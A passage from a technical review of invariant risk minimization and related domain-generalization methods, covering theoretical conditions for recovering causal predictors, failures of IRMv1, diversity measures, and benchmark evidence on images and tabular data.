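> Y ← X₁ + X₂ · N,

where N is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Both inputs are causes, but the average of Y given both is just X₁. The representation Φ(X) = X₁ satisfies the IRM constraint in every environment and has the lowest possible error, so it is an IRM solution however diverse the environments are. Once X₁ is known, though, X₂ still tells us a good deal about Y. The standard deviation of Y is 1 if X₂ = 1 and 5 if X₂ = 5. Someone who needs a prediction interval has lost the relevant input.

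When Y is binary, the probability that Y = 1 determines its whole distribution given the parents, including its spread, and a predictor with the lowest log loss outputs that probability. If the prediction claim holds, two settings of the parents with the same predicted probability also have the same distribution of Y. The predictor's output, treated as a one-number representation, therefore satisfies the independence claim. The same is true with more classes, since the predictor then outputs a probability for each. Recovery can still fail. If the probability depends only on X₁ + X₂, for example, the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) again give the same output.

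### Conditions for the right predictor

The prediction claim also needs conditions. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a set of them for nonlinear representations. They use the family of distributions from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem, which fixes only the distribution of Y given some inputs U and leaves the remaining inputs V free. For the prediction claim, U is the set of causal parents. Any IRM solution then has the lowest worst-case squared error over the whole family, provided that:

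1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across the whole family.
2. The training environments together cover every possible value of U.
3. The representation has more dimensions than U. (The proof only needs as many.)
4. The density of Y given U is continuous.

For classification with the cross-entropy loss, the last condition is instead that at least two labels have positive probability at every value of U.

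The central step of the proof shows that a representation invariant across the whole family cannot depend on V:

1. Suppose it does, so that Φ(u, v) and Φ(u, v′) differ for some u, v and v′.
2. Choose a set of Y values whose probability given u is strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Build an environment with U = u in which V equals v when Y is in this set and v′ otherwise. Build another with v and v′ swapped.
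4. Observing Φ(u, v) means that Y is certainly in the set in one environment and certainly outside it in the other, so Φ is not invariant.

The predictor is therefore a function of U alone. The best such function is the average of Y given U, and the coverage and continuity conditions ensure that training determines it everywhere.

Toyota and Fukumizu define invariance as equality of the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X), whereas the original IRM constraint under squared error compares only averages. The independence claim also holds under this stricter definition. The family contains environments that hold U at a and others that hold it at b. If Φ maps a and b to the same value, invariance requires Y to have the same distribution at both, so merging them loses no information about Y. In the example with X₂ · N, the representation X₁ is not invariant in this sense once the distribution of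 X₂ varies.

Condition 1 is the full diversity requirement. Toyota and Fukumizu call its feasibility an important unsolved problem for all invariance-based methods, with answers only for simple linear models. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the variant of the running example where only the coefficient β of the effect's equation changes, a constant representation is invariant across the training environments because Y has the same distribution in all of them. It is not invariant across the whole family, where interventions on X₁ change that distribution. Condition 1 therefore fails however many values of β the training environments include, even though IRM would not select the constant representation, because its error is high.

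Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, partly answer the question for inputs and targets with finitely many values. They assume that a few parameters generate the environments and every probability is an analytic function (one locally equal to a power series) of these parameters. Almost any two training environments are then enough to identify all the invariances of the family, as long as the final predictor is unrestricted. With infinitely many input values, their proof requires a continuum of training environments. The previous section's Gaussian example, in which a two-valued feature g passed the IRM constraint, shows that two environments can be too few in this case.

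### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Even when two environments reveal all the invariances, the practical version of IRM can choose a spurious predictor. Kamath and colleagues show this in a simplified Colored MNIST with two binary inputs. All variables are −1 or +1, and the label Y takes each value half the time. The digit X₁ matches Y 90% of the time in every environment. The colour X₂ matches Y 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table shows the predictors and their losses (half the mean squared error).

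| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, unrestricted final predictor | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear final predictor | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 approaches the linear version of IRM as its penalty weight λ grows. A stronger penalty therefore makes it rely more on colour here, and its test loss ends up higher than ERM's.

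The cause is an extra solution to the constraint. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, let a = 0.8 be the average of X₁Y, and let b be the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training environments. The slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero if

> w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

Both sides are linear in b, so if the equation holds for two values of b, it holds for all of them. This requires w₁² + w₂² = w₁a and 2w₁w₂a = w₂. If the predictor ignores colour (w₂ = 0), the solutions are the constant 0 and the causal predictor 0.8X₁. But w₁ = 1/(2a) also satisfies the second equation, and the first then gives w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²). This is positive whenever the digit agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, and then a predictor that uses colour also satisfies the equation in every environment. The original Colored MNIST has 75% agreement, so it has no such solution.

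The spurious predictor has zero penalty because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, it outputs 0.956 when both inputs are +1, where the average of Y is 0.946. When the digit is +1 and the colour −1, it outputs 0.294, where the average is 0.385. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second too low, and no single rescaling improves the loss. An unrestricted final predictor could correct each value separately, so the full constraint rejects this predictor. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues equates a zero penalty with the constraint only for linear final predictors and does not extend this equivalence to unrestricted ones.

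More environments do not help, because the spurious predictor satisfies the linear constraint at every level of colour agreement. It also has a lower loss than the causal predictor wherever colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time. In the β example, a third environment did remove the spurious solutions, because the condition was quadratic in β.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on the image version of this problem. IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, and choosing settings by training performance gave models that did about as badly as always predicting 0. So the failure was milder in practice than the theory predicts, but IRMv1 no longer outperformed ERM. The failure was clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately and colour was the invariant feature.

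Limited data cause another problem. In a version with three training environments and 75% digit agreement, linear IRM finds the causal predictor if it is given the exact probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by changing these probabilities by at most half a percentage point, the only predictor that still satisfied the constraint was the constant 0. Each additional environment adds another equation that sampling error can violate. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such errors, but nobody has a principled way to choose λ.

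### Constraining predictions given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to the form of its constraint. Under squared error, the slope is zero if the average of oY equals the average of o² in each environment, where o is the predictor's output. The average of o² can vary between environments, so the constraint doesn't require any quantity to be equal across them. For the spurious predictor in the table, both averages are 0.70 in one training environment and 0.67 in the other.

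Huh and Baidya propose comparing the environments directly. IRM requires the average label given the prediction to be the same in every environment, while their method, MRI, requires this of the average prediction given the label. The practical version, MRI-v1, only requires the average of oY to match across environments. In the two-bit example this average is 0.8w₁ + w₂b, which is the same for b = 0.6 and b = 0.5 only if w₂ = 0. Minimising the error then gives 0.8X₁. They prove that for linear predictors, MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the averages of each spurious feature times Y are in general position. The constraint is linear in the weights, so the problem is convex.

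In exchange, the distributions of Y and of the invariant features must stay the same across environments. The running example X₁ → Y → X₂ with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 violates this. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the average of oY is σ²(a + 2b), which is the same in both environments only if a = −2b. The remaining predictors are multiples of 2X₁ − X₂, which are uncorrelated with Y, so MRI-v1 returns the constant 0, whereas IRM returns X₁. Interventions on the parents of Y can therefore make MRI-v1 discard those parents, even though the same interventions help invariant causal prediction find them.

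Huh and Baidya tested IRMv1 and MRI-v1 on a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 100% and 80% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time in testing. The test loss was 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, compared with 0.24 for a model trained on data in which colour was uninformative. IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had similar accuracies, 91% and 90%, so the difference between them would not have been clear from accuracy alone. For these results, they used an optimiser designed for constrained problems. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 made nearly constant predictions and had 52% accuracy, while MRI-v1 reached 86%. On two standard image benchmarks whose environments barely overlap, neither method improved much on ERM.

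### Invariant predictors with varying losses

IRM picks the invariant predictor with the lowest *training* error, which may not be the one with the lowest worst-case error. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1, and Y is −1 or 1. In every environment, the average of Y is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The environments differ in a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3, which sets how often X₂ is 0 and how the two inputs combine to affect Y. Almost any two environments rule out every predictor that uses both inputs, so the training data are enough to identify all the invariances.

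The loss of 0.3X₁ is always 0.47, and the loss of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects 0.3X₂, however many such environments there are. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0, and the loss of 0.3X₂ rises to 0.50, the same as for always predicting 0.

Kamath and colleagues observe that requiring the joint distribution of Y and Φ(X) to stay the same across environments would solve this problem, since the loss could not vary. They consider this too strict for general use, because no representation could satisfy it if some environments had a higher proportion of positive examples than others. Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem avoids the problem differently. If U is X₁, their family includes distributions in which X₂ is unrelated to Y, so a training set that makes X₂ look invariant violates condition 1.

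### Causal features that determine the label

The classification theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu excludes labels that the causal features determine completely. Many real labels are close to this case. For example, an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow. Ahuja and colleagues, in their paper on the information bottleneck, call such features fully informative. Any representation that keeps them is invariant, whatever else it keeps, because spurious features can't add information about a label that is already certain. The invariance constraint therefore doesn't exclude representations that also keep spurious features, such as the background of the image.

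Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM loses its advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST when no labels are flipped, so the digit fully determines the label.

In Ahuja and colleagues' earlier example with one causal and one spurious binary feature, the classifiers that make no training errors differ only on feature values absent from training. For linear classification, they therefore assume that the causal features have the same support in training and testing, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee good predictions without this overlap. Linear regression does not require this assumption.

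Even with suitable overlap, invariance is not enough, so Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep less information. Suppose the causal and spurious features agree 90% of the time. A score with weight 1 on the causal feature and 0.5 on the spurious one takes four values and contains about 1.47 bits of information. A score that uses only the causal feature contains 1 bit and classifies equally well, so the bottleneck favours it. Both scores determine the causal feature and so satisfy the recovery claim. The first keeps too much information, but no sufficiency condition rules this out. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with invariance fixes key failures of this kind and still works when the causal features are only partly informative.

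### Changes to Y's equation and hidden causes

All the positive results assume that the relation between Y and its causes stays fixed. If the environments change that relation, more diversity can make IRM discard the causal feature instead of the spurious one. Suppose the digit in the two-bit example causes the label, and 10% of labels are flipped in one environment and 20% in the other, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. The average of Y given the digit is then 0.8X₁ in the first environment and 0.6X₁ in the second. IRM with an unrestricted final predictor discards the digit and returns 0.7X₂, which uses only colour. In regression the noise level in Y can vary without changing the average, but for a binary label a change in the flip rate changes the average too.

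The relation may also change only after training. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous path of environments where at first only the colour's agreement with the label varies, and later only the digit's agreement does. A learner could train on all of the infinitely many environments in the first quarter of the path and correctly identify the predictor 0.8X₁ as invariant there. That predictor's loss is 0.18 in those environments but approaches 1.62 at the far end of the path, where the digit almost always disagrees with the label.

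A hidden common cause creates a different difficulty, because the average of Y given its observed parents may not be the causal effect. Consider

> H ← N(0, 1)
>
> X₁ ← H + N(0, v)
>
> Y ← X₁ + H + N(0, 1),

where the learner does not observe H. Regressing Y on X₁ gives the coefficient 1 + 1/(1 + v), because X₁ also carries information about H. If v = 1 in every training environment, the coefficient is always 1.5, and 1.5X₁ satisfies the constraint. It is the correct average of Y given X₁ in those environments. Under do(X₁ = 10), however, the average of Y is 10 and the prediction is 15.

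If we add an environment with v = 3, where the coefficient falls to 1.25, the constant 0 becomes the only linear predictor that satisfies the constraint. Adding an environment that randomises X₁ has the same effect, because the coefficient there is 1. IRM returns the causal predictor Ŷ = X₁ only if *every* training environment randomises X₁, and in that case ERM returns it too.

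## Can diversity be measured, and do real datasets have enough of it?

A learner can measure how much the training environments differ, but not whether those differences include every kind of change that the test environment will bring. On most natural datasets, IRM and similar methods do no better than ERM. Too little diversity is one possible reason, but the evidence supports other explanations at least as well.

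### A score for diversity

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* defines a diversity score, γ. For each value of the causal features, it compares each spurious feature's conditional average across environments and takes the largest difference between any two environments for any one feature. γ is the root mean square of these differences over the values of the causal features.

The score depends on the spurious feature that varies most between environments, so it can be high even when some combination of features does not vary. Suppose Y drives two spurious features with strengths (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in another, like the means in the earlier classification example. If the part of Y that comes from its causes has variance 1, as the paper assumes, γ is 1, although the sum of the two features does not vary between the environments. Adding a third environment with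 strengths (1, 1) makes the sum vary, but γ is still 1.

The paper therefore adds a second measure. With μₑ for the vector of strengths in environment e, it is the smallest eigenvalue of

> F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments.

This eigenvalue measures variation in the direction that varies least. In the example, the third environment raises it from 0 to 1. A positive value means that F has full rank. According to the paper, that is sufficient to identify the causal features, except in finely tuned cases.

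"Identifying" here is defined by the invariance gap, which is calculated for representations that keep k linear combinations of the inputs, where k is the number of causal dimensions. A representation's gap is the largest average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between any two environments' distributions of Y given that representation. The gap is zero for the causal features, and the environments identify them if it is positive for every other representation of the same size. If the strengths μₑ are the same everywhere, all the environments have the same distribution, so every representation has a gap of zero and more data cannot identify the causal features.

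### How much data low diversity requires

With m environments and d inputs, the paper puts the critical number of examples per environment at

> n\* = C · k(d − k) / (m γ²).

The constant C depends on the noise and on how evenly the variation covers the spurious directions. With fewer than half of n\* examples, every method has a large error on some problem of this kind. With more than twice n\*, some method has an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/(nγ²). The result applies to linear Gaussian data in which the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least proportional to γ². Since C is unknown, the formula is more useful for comparisons than for planning a dataset. For example, cutting γ from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the required data by 36.

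A synthetic experiment shows a similarly strong effect. The default set-up has 20 features, four of them causal, and four environments. Increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the same as random selection, to 100%. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%. The full-rank condition would require 17 environments for the 16 spurious features, but four can be enough here because the methods choose among individual features and do not have to rule out every weighted combination.

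Even with sufficiently diverse environments and enough data, finding the causal features may take too much computation. One paper constructs problems with a single causal direction in which two environments are enough and an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data. Any fast (polynomial-time) method that succeeded on these problems would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that the paper assumes to be hard. This worst-case result depends on that assumption and does not show that typical datasets are hard. In the paper's simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

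### What the training data can reveal

Computing γ requires knowing which features are causal, so the paper proposes a substitute: the median, over all features, of the difference between a feature's largest and smallest correlation with Y across environments. For images, the paper applies it to the last-layer features of a network trained with ERM, and recommends collecting more varied environments if the value is small.

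The estimate can mislead when the distribution of the causal features changes, a case the paper's model rules out. In the running example, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the correlation of X₁ with Y is 0.71 in both environments, and that of X₂ rises only from 0.976 to 0.988. The median range of these correlations is 0.006, yet with unlimited data the two environments are enough for linear IRM to recover the causal predictor. If instead only the variance of X₁ changes, from 1 to 9, and all other noise variances are 1, the ranges are 0.24 and 0.14. Their median is much higher, at 0.19, but IRM keeps using X₂, which is an effect of Y, however many such environments there are.

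A low value can also mean that the network has already learned to ignore the spurious feature. As the paper's IRM network trained on Colored MNIST, its accuracy on the worst group of examples rose from 71% to 84%, while the diversity estimate for its features fell from 0.040 to 0.011. The paper therefore measures diversity on ERM features.

No statistic can detect a kind of shift that is absent from training. A spurious feature that does not vary between the training environments has a range of zero, just like a stable causal feature. Statistics also can't show how large a future shift will be. For colour in Colored MNIST, the invariance gap between the two training environments is 0.044. Including the test environment would raise it about 40-fold, to 1.76.

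### Why two environments were enough in Colored MNIST

In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRM came close to the test accuracy of a greyscale model after training on two environments, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time.

We can see why two environments were enough by treating each picture as two bits, the label that the digit suggests and the label that the colour suggests. The digit is right 75% of the time. If labels 0 and 1 are equally common, the probability that the true label is 1 is as follows.

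| Digit suggests | Colour suggests | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92% | 96% |
| 1 | 0 | 43% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 57% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 8% | 4% |

Every row changes between the environments, so an invariant representation cannot leave any row on its own. It must merge all four or group them in pairs. Grouping by colour gives 80% and 20% in the first environment but 90% and 10% in the second. Grouping by whether digit and colour match gives 50% in both environments, which is useless for prediction. Only grouping by digit is both stable and informative, giving 75% and 25% in each environment.

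The argument relies on colour having only two values and could fail for a continuous range of shades, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* varies how much the training environments differ in colour noise (how often colour disagrees with the label). It also reports results on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

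| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

These results are weaker evidence for the value of diversity than they appear. ERM ignores environment labels, yet it gains about as much from diversity as IRM on Colored MNIST and more on the other two datasets. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the spurious bias shared by the environments falls from 0.9 to 0, so there is much less spurious correlation to learn. Something similar probably happens on Colored MNIST. If two equally large environments differ in colour noise by 0.8, colour agrees with the label between 40% and 60% of the time in the pooled data, which makes it a weak predictor for ERM. At zero diversity the environments do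 not differ, so IRM's seven-point lead there cannot come from differences between them.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows that the direction of the added variation matters a lot. Adding a fourth Colored MNIST environment, in which colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, left the methods' worst accuracy far below their median. Adding one with 20% agreement instead brought the two much closer. When the 10% environment is held out for testing, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case and 63% in the second. The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so adding the 20% environment makes colour the weaker cue even for ERM.

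### Comparisons on natural images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, to compare nine methods for predicting in new environments under three rules for choosing their settings. They found that carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art on all the datasets. The published version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), reports that ERM also had a higher average than the best earlier results, even when the best competitor was chosen separately for each dataset. On Rotated MNIST, with unrotated digits as the test environment, ERM scored 95.9% and DIVA, a specialised method, scored 95.3%.

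Most of these datasets were not designed to test whether a model avoids relying on spurious correlations, which is the purpose of IRM. In Rotated MNIST, all images in an environment are rotated by the same angle, so the angle carries no information about the digit within that environment. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST contain no explicit spurious correlations.

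*OoD-Bench* (2021) separates two kinds of shift that such comparisons often mix. In a "diversity shift", the test data contain features absent from training, such as a new drawing style. This term does not refer to diversity between training environments. In a "correlation shift", features seen in training have a different relation to the label in the test data. The paper finds that one kind dominates in most datasets and that most methods do not perform equally well on both. IRM addresses correlation shift, so its results on diversity shift are weak evidence about whether it can remove spurious features.

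More recent methods have made gains on image benchmarks, but they start from networks pretrained on web-scale data, so it is unclear whether the gains come from better methods or from the pretraining (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*).

### Causal features in tabular data

Tables of personal data allow a more direct test, because researchers can judge which columns are causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 classification tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task they chose a strict set of causal features and a broader set of "arguably causal" ones. They then trained about 42,000 models, both ordinary and specialised, on each set and on all the features. In one task, on diabetes, the environments are racial groups. Four of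 the 25 features are causal, including education and former smoking, and six are effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

Models using all the features had the best accuracy in both the training and the test environments in all 16 tasks, within error bars. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less from training to test than that of models using only the causal features. In the five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved test accuracy.

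This is strong evidence against restricting models to known causes in data of this kind, but weaker evidence about the true causal parents. The strict sets are small. In two hospital tasks, five of the 7,491 features count as causal. In seven tasks, models trained on the strict set did little more than predict the most common label. The broader sets are less likely to omit causes, but they may include effects. Nastl and Hardt found that misclassifying a single feature generally could not explain the results.

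Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and similar methods. None of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and in three tasks IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on the causal feature selections. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. An empty result can mean that the environments lacked diversity because nothing upstream of the target changed, or that the test rejected every set because no invariant set exists.

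Nastl and Hardt suggest that the environments may be reweightings of one another, in which case the best classifier for one would be the best for all. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, because the relation between inputs and target then stays the same, but weights that also depend on the target can change the best classifier. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features give the best test accuracy only after a strong shift.

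### Would a benchmark reveal reliance on spurious features?

A spurious feature can vary between environments and still improve predictions in all of them. If colour in the Colored MNIST test environment agreed with the label 80% of the time instead of 10%, a classifier that followed colour would be 80% accurate, and one that followed the digit 75%. ERM would then score higher than a classifier that followed the digit, despite relying on the spurious feature.

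Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift does reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much noisier in testing. Under these conditions, higher accuracy in training environments no longer reliably means higher accuracy in new ones. Most of the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still show this positive relation, known as "accuracy on the line", so they are poor tests of robustness to spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark suite,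 and a collection of online comments.

The same article describes a case where the shift would matter. A network trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images relied on the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis. It would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

A positive relation over a whole test set can also hide failures on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate in training did worse. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. A method that looks for such examples can be expected to find some by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for groups this large whose examples share recognisable content.

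*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that the best method often differs between benchmarks built around spurious correlations, that some of these benchmarks are not valid tests, and that only a few methods do well across different tasks.

These criticisms mean that ERM's success on a benchmark is not evidence that the benchmark's training environments lack diversity. IRM needs diverse training environments to detect a spurious feature, but whether removing that feature improves test performance depends on the shift at test time. A dataset can have diverse training environments without such a shift, or the shift without diverse training environments.

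### Weighing the explanations

Unsuitable test shifts don't fully explain IRM's poor results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in testing, a shift that should favour IRM. The specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the added correlation. Insufficient differences between the training environments or poor optimisation could explain this remaining gap.

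Label noise, which is unusually high in Colored MNIST, may explain part of the contrast between artificial and natural data. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that when data is limited, noisy labels make ERM rely more on spurious features and affect specialised methods less. The specialised methods therefore did better than ERM in synthetic experiments, but not consistently on real benchmarks. Qiao and Low conjecture that spurious correlations are less of a problem for ERM in practice.

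The environments may also vary in a way that calls for a different kind of invariance. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, study problems in which a hidden common cause links the label to a spurious factor, and only the distribution of that hidden cause varies. They prove that these problems have three possible causal structures:

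- An eye disease affects a photograph of the retina, as does the lighting in the clinic. The distribution of the useful features given the label is stable.
- Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease. The distribution of the label given its causes is stable, as IRM assumes.
- Readers judge whether a product review is helpful, and their mood is related to the writer's. The overall distribution of the useful features is stable.

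More environments of the first or third kind would not necessarily make IRM the right method.

When a cause is hidden, the observed inputs may also have no useful invariant relation to the target. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate an input X and a hidden variable that both affect Y, with the hidden variable's mean changing between environments. Y rises with X within each environment but falls with X in the pooled data. IRM and ERM both learned the wrong direction. Adding summaries of X's distribution in each environment, such as its mean, corrected the direction because the summaries carry information about the hidden variable. However, they also make the predictor depend on the environment, which IRM aims to avoid.

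This could explain why non-causal columns help in the tabular tasks, since they may act as proxies for hidden causes. Consistent with this, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that in the same tasks, several features Nastl and Hardt classified as causal change their relation to the target between environments, while some non-causal features are stable. The tasks therefore violate the assumptions behind causal prediction, and greater diversity would only make IRM discard more of the causal features.

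Reddy and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets and measured accuracy in new environments. Their results are relevant to the role of optimisation.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ERM | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

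The first column is the most informative. On the causal features, IRM does 8.5 points worse than ERM on new data and 12.6 points worse in the training environments (67.9% against 80.5%), so the problem is not specific to new data. If these features had a stable relation to the target, the ERM solution would already satisfy the IRM constraint, and IRM should do equally well. Either the optimisation fails, or the relation varies and the penalty removes useful information. A lack of diversity would not produce this pattern, because with identical environments the constraint would not rule out the ERM solution.

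Average test accuracy alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, propose dividing a method's error into components. Better datasets would also help. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tasks where causal methods may have an advantage: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.
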